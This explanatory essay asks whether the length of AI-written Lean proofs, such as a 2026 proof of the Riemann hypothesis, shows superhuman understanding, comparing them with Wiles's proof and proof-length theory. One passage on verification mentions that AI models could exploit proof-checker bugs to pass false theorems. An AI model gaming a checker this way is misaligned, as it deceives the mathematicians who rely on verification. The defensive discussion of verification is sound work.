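# Is proof length evidence of superhuman comprehension? AI proofs compared with Wiles's proof and other long human proofs

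## What is being asked, and what do proof, length and understanding mean?

In 2026 AI systems began to produce correct mathematical proofs that no person has read from beginning to end. The best-known example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, made the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it on November 20, 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. Within a day other mathematicians had confirmed by computer that the proof is correct, but the check did not show how it works. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

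Commentators quickly turned from the proof to the abilities of AI. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, called the proof "very long and complex and alien-seeming" and then described a future in which AI increasingly outpaces human intelligence. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI "had overtaken humans" in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. Neither argues from length alone, but their remarks could easily be turned into such an argument: an AI wrote a correct proof that is too long for anyone to read, so the AI must understand more than we do.

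That is not a silly thought. A first-year student who can't follow a lecturer's proof is usually right to conclude that the lecturer understands more. The trouble is that the argument runs together four claims:

- the theorem is true;
- the system found something that people had not found;
- the system understands the proof;
- the system understands the proof better than any human expert could.

One of these can easily be present without another. Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that Anthropic's AI also produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is true, but its truth was not a discovery, because Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. A program that tests numbers one by one until it finds a counterexample to an open conjecture makes a discovery without understanding why the counterexample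 exists. A good graduate student can understand a proof even though the supervisor understands it better.

The word "could" also matters. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a competent person can follow it from beginning to end. The fact that nobody has read a proof in the week since its release is not nearly enough to show that nobody could ever follow the argument in any form.

### Informal and formal proof

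An informal proof is an argument written for mathematicians. It stays short because it skips steps that the reader can supply and cites published results instead of proving them again. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe such proofs as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and dependent on what the mathematical community already understands.

A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, so that a program can check it. Formalization is the translation of an informal proof into a formal one. A small example shows the difference. Suppose a, b and c are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), with a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Then a ≤ c + 1. The informal proof takes one sentence, which is more than most mathematicians would write: a is at most b, which is at most c, which is less than c + 1.

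Here is the same theorem in Lean, the proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) behind most of the AI proofs discussed here. The example comes, with the names changed, from Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*:

```
theorem small_step (a b c : Nat)
    (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
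```

The first two lines state the theorem and name its two assumptions `hab` and `hbc`. The line that begins with `have` uses a result in Lean's library about chains of inequalities to prove an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, named `hac`. The last line applies another library result, that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. A lemma is an intermediate result that can be reused once it is proved, and `hac` is a small example.

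`have` and `exact` are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. Lean turns them into a single object called the proof term, which contains every step in full. The kernel, a small component of Lean, then checks that term and not the tactics, as Aryal notes.

Lean can check proofs because it treats them as programs. A proof that A implies B is a program that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, and checking it means checking that the inputs and outputs fit. In the example, the library result `Nat.le_trans` takes a proof that one number is at most a second and a proof that the second is at most a third. The kernel confirms that `hab` and `hbc` are proofs of that form and that the middle number, b, is the same in both. The output is a proof that a ≤ c. The kernel checks each later step the same way, which doesn't require knowing where the proof is going.

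The same is true at a much larger scale. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's kernel checked all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof and rejected nothing. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes without learning any number theory.

Formal proofs in Lean can cite earlier work from Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in that language. People wrote most of Mathlib, and other contributors review each addition before it goes in. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. If a proof needs a standard inequality that is in Mathlib, it can cite it in a few characters. If Mathlib lacks the result, the author has to prove it, and those lines count towards the length of the new proof. The line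 count of a Lean project therefore depends partly on what other people had already added to Mathlib.

### What a successful check establishes

On November 12, 2026, eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard set out four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean.

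**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version, which Asher reproduces in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), adds the condition that a, b and c are positive. Published work also contains mismatches. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

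No checker can settle this question, since it concerns what people mean by a sentence. But the amount a person has to read can be small. For the Riemann proof it is about twenty lines, and nobody has to read the other 17 million to know that the theorem is true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines those lines clause by clause. One clause excludes the negative even numbers, where the zeta function has well-known zeros that the hypothesis does not concern. Without that clause, −2 would be a counterexample to the statement.

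**Does the code compile?** Code compiles if Lean gets through all of it without errors. For a very large proof, this depends mostly on hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

**Does the code prove that statement?** Lean code can compile without proving it. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and the editor can show a theorem as proved even if something it depends on ends in `sorry`. Code can also change what the symbols in a statement mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for such cases. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file.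 According to comparator's entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the code proves the same statement, that it uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it.

**Does the proof exploit a bug?** The kernel is a program, and a bug in it could let it accept a false theorem. This became a more pressing concern in 2026, when AI models got good at finding such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in the kernel and other checkers, though he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, which are thought unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

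The Riemann proof passed on all four counts, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through them one at a time. It leaves the proof's new ideas for mathematicians to explain in later work. It is right to separate the two tasks, because none of Buzzard's questions concerns understanding. McBurnett ran checks on all the formal proofs in OpenAI's release and reports that he understood none of them.

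The questions also don't distinguish a good proof from a bad one. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but doesn't check whether anyone should care. If someone pasted ten thousand such certified sums into the small theorem above, it would be ten thousand lines longer and still pass every test.

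### Units of length

Reports of how long a proof is use at least six different units.

| Unit | What it counts | What can change the number while the argument stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Typeset text, usually of an informal proof | Layout, and how much the author leaves to the reader |
| Lines | Lines in the source files of a formal proof | Line breaks, comments, blank lines, what the library already contains |
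| Words | Words of prose | How much of the argument sits in formulas |
| Tokens | The chunks of text that a language model reads and writes | The model's way of splitting text, and whether the count includes failed attempts |
| Proof-term size | Steps (nodes) in the object that the kernel checks | How much of the work automatic tactics did |
| Bytes | Storage space | File format, length of names |

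There is no fixed ratio between the lines of source in a formal proof and the steps in its proof term. A tactic that takes one line of source can settle a piece of arithmetic by generating a proof term with many steps.

Length can mislead even when it is always measured in lines. Anthropic researchers working with Claude rewrote the Riemann proof in two editions within a week of its release. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, gives three lengths for the same files, those of the more compact edition: about 76,000 lines of code, 95,000 with comments, and 113,000 with comments and blank lines. Different texts that prove the same theorem vary far more. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, records 17,507,967 lines for the original, 13,737,791 after volunteers trimmed it, and 477,927 for the more readable new edition. A length can therefore be given only for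 a particular text of the proof.

Converting between lines and pages is even less reliable. Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on 14.7 million lines of the original corresponding to a written version of 250,000 pages. But Alpöge later said that the 250,000 pages were a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 310 pages, and I would not trust either estimate.

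### Understanding

Understanding a proof here means being able to explain, shorten, repair, vary and extend it, as well as state or check it. Someone who understands the small theorem can explain that b only links a to c, and that the "+ 1" makes the conclusion weaker than necessary, since a ≤ c already holds. They can shorten the Lean version by dropping the named claim `hac` and joining the two library results directly. If the second assumption weakens to b ≤ c + 1, the Lean code above fails because a ≤ c no longer follows, but they can repair it by chaining the two assumptions to get a ≤ c + 1 directly. They also know that no repair will work if the assumption weakens to b ≤ c + 2, because a = b = 2 and c = 0 is then a counterexample. They can vary the theorem by moving it from natural numbers to fractions, and extend it to a chain of fifty inequalities. Lean's kernel checks the proof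 more reliably than any person, but it can do none of these other things.

Philosophers have offered richer definitions, but this working definition applies to people and AI systems on the same terms, and one can test whether they meet it. The abilities come in degrees, and a person or system may have some without others. Superhuman comprehension of a piece of mathematics means having these abilities to a greater degree than the best human experts on it. Writing a long proof is not one of the abilities, so linking length to understanding requires evidence about what makes proofs long.

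## What makes a proof long, and when would length be evidence of anything?

Proofs can be long for many reasons, and a good idea often makes them shorter. Suppose 0 has some property P, and x + 1 has it whenever a number x does. We want to prove that 1,048,576 (2²⁰) has it too.

The direct proof climbs one number at a time. P(0) gives P(1), P(1) gives P(2), and after 1,048,576 steps we get there. The alternative is to prove some lemmas first:

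- Lemma 1: for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2). Use the original rule twice.
- Lemma 2: for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 4). Use Lemma 1 twice.
- Lemma 3: for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 8). Use Lemma 2 twice.

Each lemma advances twice as far as the one before, so Lemma 20 advances by 2²⁰, and applying it to 0 finishes the proof. The proof takes 41 steps, two for each of the 20 lemmas and one at the end. Another 20 lemmas would add 40 steps to the short proof and make the long one about a million times longer. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) uses almost the same example and compares the long proof to writing a number as a row of strokes and the short one to writing it in binary.

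Without lemmas, the proof can't skip any step. Suppose it omits the step from P(700) to P(701). Everything it still uses is true if P(n) means "n is at most 700", since 0 is at most 700 and only the omitted step fails. But 1,048,576 is not at most 700, so the proof can't be valid. The same is true of every other step. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, uses this argument for much larger numbers.

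Whoever wrote the 41-step proof noticed that the same move works from any starting point, and so can build on itself. Writing the million-step proof required no insight, so judging the two writers' understanding by length would rank them in the wrong order.

A short proof doesn't guarantee insight either. Hetzl and colleagues built an algorithm that takes a proof without lemmas, looks for patterns in it, and constructs lemmas that shorten it. It shortens one family of proofs exponentially. They wanted it because the automated provers of the time typically produced proofs without lemmas, which are easier to search for, so the length of those proofs reflected the search method. Still, a lack of useful lemmas usually indicates less understanding, and it makes a proof longer.

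### What it costs to do without lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". His procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof with lemmas into one without them.

Removing lemmas makes a proof longer, and Carbone and Semmes's *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains why. Suppose a proof establishes a lemma A once, then uses it to derive both B and C. Without the lemma, the author has to prove A twice. If the proof of A used another lemma twice, the final text contains four copies of that lemma's proof. Twenty levels of this doubling produce over a million copies, which is how the 41 steps above turn back into 1,048,576.

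A lemma used only once doesn't shorten a proof, because the same argument would appear once without it. By Aryal's accounting, naming a two-step argument and using it twice makes a proof slightly longer, while doing the same with a ten-step argument makes it shorter. An author who names every stage to help the reader may therefore write a longer proof than one who doesn't.

The growth can be much worse than exponential, as Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed around 1980. We can see how by adding one idea to the doubling example. Let J(x) be the statement that strides of length 2ˣ are allowed, meaning that P(y) implies P(y + 2ˣ) for every y. Then J(0) is the original rule and J(20) is Lemma 20. Two strides of 2ˣ make one of 2ˣ⁺¹, so J(x) implies J(x + 1) for every x. So J, like P, holds at 0, and if it holds at any number, it holds at the next.

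We can therefore use the same method on J. Let K(x) be the statement that, for every y, J(y) implies J(y + 2ˣ). It takes about 20 steps to get from K(0) to K(20). K(20) and J(0) together give J(1,048,576), which together with P(0) gives P(2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶). A proof without lemmas would need at least 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ steps, a number with 315,653 digits. We could then use the method on K, and so on, and each level would add another exponent to the tower.

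Pudlak shows that the size of such proofs grows only polynomially with the number of levels if they use lemmas, but faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height if they don't. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss 2012) brought the minimum growth from removing lemmas close to the known maximum. That growth is a tower of exponentials whose height is roughly the depth of nesting in the most complicated lemma.

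These examples are artificial, but the effect also appears in ordinary mathematics. The pigeonhole principle is that if you put n + 1 balls into n boxes, some box gets at least two. Logicians can write it as a separate statement for each n in the simplest kind of logic, which has no "for all". Carbone and Semmes note that proofs of these statements grow polynomially with n if they use lemmas and exponentially if they don't.

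Proofs in working mathematics seem to stay far from the extremes. Aryal found that naming repeated pieces could halve the length of only 2.1% of the Mathlib proofs he measured. That figure probably understates how much lemmas can shorten proofs, since he counts two pieces as repeats only if they are identical. In the million-step proof, the step from 0 to 1 is different from the step from 1 to 2, so by his measure the proof could not be shortened at all.

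### Theorems with no short proof

Some theorems need long proofs no matter who writes them. The argument for this relies on a 1936 result that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof.

There is no computable function f such that every provable statement with n symbols has a proof with at most f(n) symbols. If there were, a program could take any statement, compute f(n), and check every text up to that length. If none of them was a proof, the statement would have no proof. The program could therefore decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

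No computable function of a statement's length therefore bounds the length of its shortest proof, however fast the function grows. Carbone and Semmes suggest that some true statements may take too long for us to understand in practice. The same applies to AI systems, whose time and memory are also finite.

The minimum length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Mathematical induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. Anyone allowed to use induction on P can prove P(1,048,576) in a couple of steps without doubling, so the 41-step proof is clever only if induction on P isn't allowed.

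Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten proofs enormously. One example is a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

If G did have such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the proof exists, and so refute G, contradicting itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, G is true. Peano arithmetic can even prove G, by checking every text shorter than a googolplex symbols and finding that none is a proof of G, but that proof is at least a googolplex symbols long. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a proof of G that fits on a page.

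Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples than G. One, about finite trees, has a short proof from stronger axioms, but its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is longer than an exponential tower of a thousand 2s.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that savings like this are normal. Take a theory T that includes basic arithmetic, and add an axiom A that T can't prove. Suppose that from the length of a theorem's proof in T plus A, we could compute a limit on the length of its shortest proof in T alone, whenever T can prove it. For any statement S, "A or S" has a proof in T plus A about as long as the statement itself. We could therefore compute how far to search for a proof of "A or S" in T, if one exists.

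But T proves "A or S" exactly when S follows from T together with "not A". The search would therefore let a program decide what follows from T and "not A", and no program can do that for theories of arithmetic. So no computable function limits how much adding A as an axiom can shorten proofs. Pudlak, who gives this proof, finds the result rather disturbing for anyone hoping to show that a theorem has no short proof, because one extra axiom can change whether it has one.

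New vocabulary can shorten proofs even when it doesn't make anything new provable. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds the notion of a class to the usual axioms of set theory. Both systems prove the same statements about sets, but Pudlak shows that adding classes shortens some proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. Similarly, Hetzl and colleagues say that in ordinary mathematics, notions such as group and vector space grew out of steps that many proofs had in common.

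None of this helps much in judging whether a particular long proof had to be long. Pudlak's example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Only long proofs of it were known when he wrote, and nobody could show that there was no short one. Logicians could prove that a statement had no short proof only if the statement was artificial, or if it was natural but the formal system was very weak.

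A long proof of a theorem doesn't show that the theorem has no shorter proof. One could in principle rule out a shorter proof by checking every shorter text, but an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of just 200 characters, which is too many to check.

If a theorem has no short proof, any mathematician who proves it, however able, has to write a long one. So length with this cause doesn't show how well the author understands the theorem.

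### Length that comes from the writing

Length that comes from gaps in the library mostly depends on what other people have already formalized. Someone who knows the subject well may sometimes reduce it a little by finding a proof that uses results the library already has.

How finely a proof's steps are divided also has little to do with the author's understanding, at least in Lean, where everyone has to spell out every step or call a tactic that does. Aryal gives the example of a Mathlib proof that a particular 8-by-8 table of integers, the Cartan matrix of E₈, has determinant 1. Its proof term has about 560,000 steps because a tactic writes out the same pieces many times. Naming the repeated pieces would cut this to about 21,000, and the version that is 27 times longer doesn't seem to reflect correspondingly more understanding of the matrix.

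In an informal proof, the size of the steps can tell us more about the writer's understanding than the length does. Experts know which steps their readers can supply, while a student who isn't sure tends to write everything down. But an expert writing for students will also write everything down.

Dead ends are claims that the author proved but didn't need. They are weak evidence that the author doesn't understand the proof. Someone who understands a proof knows what its conclusion depends on and can remove the rest, but a program can also find unused claims, and an author who understands the proof may not bother to remove them. Detours are stronger evidence of a lack of understanding. If an author proves "A and B" and then uses only A, every line may seem necessary, even those that prove only B.

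Padding a proof takes no understanding, as the example of the ten thousand pasted sums showed. So a system that has found even one proof can make it arbitrarily long by padding it.

Understanding can also make a proof longer, because people who understand a proof often add examples, motivation and named intermediate steps to explain it. These additions, rather than the length itself, are evidence of understanding. They also tend to make a proof easier to read, so they can't be why a proof is unreadable.

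### Length as a likelihood ratio

These causes can be combined using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds you started with by this ratio gives the odds you should end with. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

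Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of systems that understand the mathematics would produce a proof as long as the one we have, and that 80% of systems that don't understand it would. Nobody has measured these percentages. The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the system understands should lower that to about 43%. Because a proof this long is quite likely either way, its length is only weak evidence against understanding.

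If we swap the two percentages, the ratio becomes 1.33 and the 50% rises to 57%. So whether length is evidence for or against comprehension depends on which group writes longer proofs. Missing lemmas, dead ends and detours all suggest that systems that don't understand write longer ones.

The main reason is that long proofs and hard theorems go together. Proving a theorem that has defeated experts for a century may well be evidence of understanding, and such a proof is often long. That can make length look like the evidence when the difficulty of the theorem is doing the work. The following numbers, again only illustrative, show how:

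| Among correct proofs | By systems that understand | By systems that do not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem is hard | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| The proof is long, if the theorem is hard | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| The proof is long, if the theorem is easier | 10% | 15% | 0.67 |
| The proof is long, whatever the theorem | 45% | 28% | 1.6 |

The last row is calculated from the others. For the systems that understand, 60% of 70% is 42%, and 10% of the remaining 30% is 3%, which gives a total of 45%. The same calculation for the other systems gives 28%.

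If we know only that a system has written a long, correct proof, the ratio is 1.6, so length is evidence of understanding, but only because it suggests that the theorem was hard. Once we know how hard the theorem was, length is slight evidence against understanding, for both hard and easier theorems.

We know that famous problems are hard before they are proved. Mathematicians knew this about the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof of November 2026. In the table, learning that the theorem is hard multiplies the odds by 3.5, and then learning that its proof is long lowers the combined multiplier to about 2.6. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.6 instead would give 5.6, which counts the difficulty twice.

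One could question the 3.5, because a system could solve a hard problem by a huge search that nobody would call understanding. That objection is about what a problem's difficulty shows, and the length of the proof won't resolve it.

To judge whether a proof's length is evidence of superhuman comprehension, we should compare a system that understands the mathematics better than the best human experts with one that understands it about as well as they do but works much faster and never gets tired. Either could write millions of lines. It is hard to see why the first would write more, and it might well write fewer.

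### The difficulty of keeping a long argument consistent

The best argument for treating length as evidence is that a long proof gives its author more chances to go wrong. Suppose an author gets each step right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the proof. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

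An author who gets each step right 99.99% of the time would have a 37% chance of getting through the same 10,000 steps. A correct proof of that length would therefore favour the more reliable author by a factor of about 8,000, far larger than 0.75. Real errors aren't independent, and many are easy to repair, so the true factor would be smaller. Within those limits the argument is sound, and it explains why we are right to be impressed when someone does a long calculation correctly by hand.

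Proof assistants greatly weaken this argument. A system that writes Lean can check each lemma as it goes and retry the ones that fail. Even if only half its attempts succeed, it can prove 10,000 lemmas in about 20,000 attempts. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and the chance of finishing no longer drops sharply as the proof gets longer. A correct final proof shows that the checker worked and that the system kept trying.

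Completing a very long proof is still evidence that the system can plan and organise, and the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is probably well above 1. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it is worth proving, so a system with no workable plan could go on proving true but useless lemmas indefinitely. In a project with thousands of files, the lemmas also have to fit together. If a basic lemma is slightly too weak, everything that relies on it fails.

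Organising a proof is still a different ability from understanding the mathematics in it. You can use a lemma without knowing how its proof works, as long as you know what it states. Similarly, engineers on large software projects keep millions of lines of code working together although none of them understands the whole. An AI system could likewise handle each part of a proof competently without being able to explain why the theorem is true.

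Length would be better evidence if the author had worked without a proof checker, and if other people had then tried hard to shorten the proof and failed. The first condition rules out proofs that a system wrote with Lean checking its work, but most famous long human proofs meet it.

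## What did the length of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reflect?

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in 1995 as two papers, one of 109 pages by Wiles alone and one of 20 pages with his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles had no proof checker to catch his mistakes, and he says in the 1997 NOVA documentary *The Proof* that he never used a computer. Number theorists consider the proof one of the great achievements of their subject. If the length of a proof is ever good evidence of its author's understanding, it should be in this case.

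### From Fermat's equation to elliptic curves

Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem indirectly, by proving a theorem about elliptic curves. Other mathematicians had already shown that this theorem would imply Fermat's, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables, such as y² + y = x³ − x². We can count its solutions modulo a prime p, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by p. This equation has 4 solutions modulo 2, 4 modulo 3, 4 modulo 5 and 9 modulo 7. Subtracting each count from its prime gives −2, −1, 1 and −2.

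Now multiply out this infinite product:

q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)²… × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)²…

The result begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷. The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, the same four numbers as before, and the match continues for every prime. The product is a modular form, a function with unusually many symmetries. An elliptic curve is modular if its counts match the coefficients of a modular form in this way.

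Such a match is not apparent from the equation, but in the 1950s and 1960s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles notes in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), the longer of the two papers, that before his work mathematicians had proved this for only finitely many families of curves.

The conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem by contradiction:

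1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Looking at primes is enough, because Fermat and Euler had dealt with the exponents 3 and 4, and every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.
2. Use the numbers to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). In 1985 Gerhard Frey suggested that this curve would be too strange to be modular.
3. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey was right. Every modular form has a level, which is 11 for the product above. Ribet showed that if the Frey curve were modular, its counts would also agree, up to multiples of p, with a modular form of level 2. There is no such form.
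4. Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. Semistable means, roughly, that no more than two of the three zeros of the cubic ever coincide modulo a prime. The Frey curve meets this condition.

The Frey curve would therefore have to be both modular and not modular, so a, b and c can't exist. The fourth step takes up nearly all of the 129 pages.

### Matching two rings

A rule lets us add two points on an elliptic curve to get a third. For nine points, including the zero point, adding three copies of the point gives zero. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle the nine points. We can write each shuffle as a 2-by-2 matrix of numbers modulo 3, and the collection of these matrices is the curve's mod 3 representation. Doing the same with 9, 27, 81 and so on in place of 3 gives increasingly detailed representations. If a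 single modular form produces all of them, the curve is modular.

Wiles started from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which shows that the mod 3 representation comes from a modular form whenever it is irreducible, meaning it doesn't break up into simpler pieces. In *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* (1995), Faltings stresses that the prime 3 is special. The matrices modulo 3 form a group with a simple enough structure for the theorem to apply, but this start is impossible for 5 or any larger prime.

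Wiles then had to extend the argument from mod 3 to mod 9, mod 27 and all higher powers of 3. A lifting is a more detailed representation that agrees with the mod 3 one. He compared two rings, which are systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication. The deformation ring R, which comes from a theory of Barry Mazur's, encodes all the liftings with certain natural properties. The Hecke ring T encodes only the liftings that come from modular forms. R maps onto T, and if the map loses no information, the two rings are the same. In that case every lifting that R encodes comes from a modular form, including the curve's own.

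The two rings are hard to compare directly. In spring 1991 Wiles found that he could compare two numbers instead, one computed from R and the other from T. The number for R is always at least as large as the number for T, and under suitable conditions R = T if the two numbers are equal. So Wiles could prove R = T by proving an upper bound on the number for R, as Rubin explains in his review of *Modular Elliptic Curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*.

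Wiles began with the strictest conditions on the liftings. When he relaxed them, the numbers for R and T could both change, but he could bound how much R's number grew and show that T's grew by at least as much. To settle the strictest case, he and Taylor enlarged both rings by allowing extra behaviour at carefully chosen auxiliary primes. In the version Faltings describes, the enlarged rings tend towards rings of power series (polynomials that may go on for ever) in the same number of variables, which are easy to compare and are equal. Removing the extra behaviour then gives R = T.

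That left the curves whose mod 3 representation is reducible. Given such a curve E, Wiles found a second curve with the same mod 5 representation but an irreducible mod 3 representation. The argument at 3 shows that the second curve is modular, so the mod 5 representation it shares with E comes from a modular form. The lifting argument at 5 then shows that E is modular. If the mod 5 representation of E is also reducible, modularity follows directly, as Cheng and McLarty (2026) note in *On the Depth of Wiles's Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

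### What the page count hides

Some of the 129 pages contain no new argument. The first 12 summarise the results and describe how Wiles found them, and the first chapter opens with Mazur's theory and the refinements Wiles needed. The main new ideas are the comparison of the two numbers, the method of relaxing the conditions, the auxiliary primes and the switch from 3 to 5.

Wiles also left much of the argument out of the 129 pages because he could cite it. By the page ranges in Rubin's review, Ribet's paper on the Frey curve is 46 pages long, Mazur's on deformations is 53, a paper by Ravi Ramakrishna that extends Mazur's theory is 18, and Tunnell's is 3. Together they total 120 pages, nearly the length of the proof itself, not counting a book by Langlands and everything that these works cite.

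The division between what Wiles proved in his paper and what he cited is partly accidental. One of the results he cited was proved by his student Ramakrishna, to whom he had given the problem in 1989 because the proof needed it. If Wiles had proved that result himself in an extra section, his paper would have been longer, but he wouldn't have understood Fermat's Last Theorem any better. If he had written thirty years earlier, he would have had to supply most of the other cited work too.

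People disagree about how long the proof is. Cheng and McLarty give 90 pages, Wiles gives 150 in NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, and John Conway gives 200 in the documentary. Accounts of the argument vary much more in length. Faltings conveys the main ideas in four pages, while Darmon, Diamond and Taylor needed about 150 for a detailed exposition, which is longer than the original. Some of the extra pages cover background that Wiles had assumed his readers would know. Murty, reviewing the exposition for MathSciNet, found it very readable and recommended it for graduate study.

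So the length mostly reflected how much technical work the method required, and how much of that work other people had already published.

### The gap and the repair

Wiles began work in late summer 1986, as soon as he heard of Ribet's result, and told almost nobody. In early 1993 he tested part of the argument by teaching it at Princeton as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students didn't know what the calculations were for, and within a few weeks they had all stopped coming, leaving only Nick Katz, a colleague who knew the secret. The lectures revealed no errors.

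Wiles announced the proof at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, England, on June 21–23, 1993. Experts widely acclaimed it (Stewart, 1995, *Fermat's Final Fling*). Six referees then examined the manuscript. One of them, Katz, spent July and August going through it line by line and sent Wiles questions almost every day. Two replies in a row didn't satisfy him.

By the autumn Wiles had realised the gap was real. He had extended a recent method of Matthias Flach's to get the upper bound he needed, but his construction was incomplete. He told NOVA that even a mathematician would need to study the manuscript for two or three months to understand the error. Katz had attended the whole course without noticing it.

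Taylor joined Wiles in January 1994. They tried to repair the construction and failed. They then tried a new argument with the prime 2, but were stuck by the end of August. Taylor still wasn't convinced that the original construction couldn't be fixed, so Wiles took one last look, hoping at least to explain exactly why it didn't work. On September 19 he saw how to get the bound from an approach he had abandoned in 1991, which was based on auxiliary primes.

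Since then, Ehud de Shalit had told him about a useful result while they were at the Cambridge conference. Wiles had also switched to better auxiliary primes, "almost unconsciously", while giving a lecture at Princeton on a part of the argument that Henri Darmon had encouraged him to explain. Wiles and Taylor spent the next few days checking the details, and most of the new argument is in their 20-page paper. Faltings points out that the new argument goes around the gap instead of closing it. Even so, Rubin describes the published proof as very close to the outline that Wiles gave in Cambridge.

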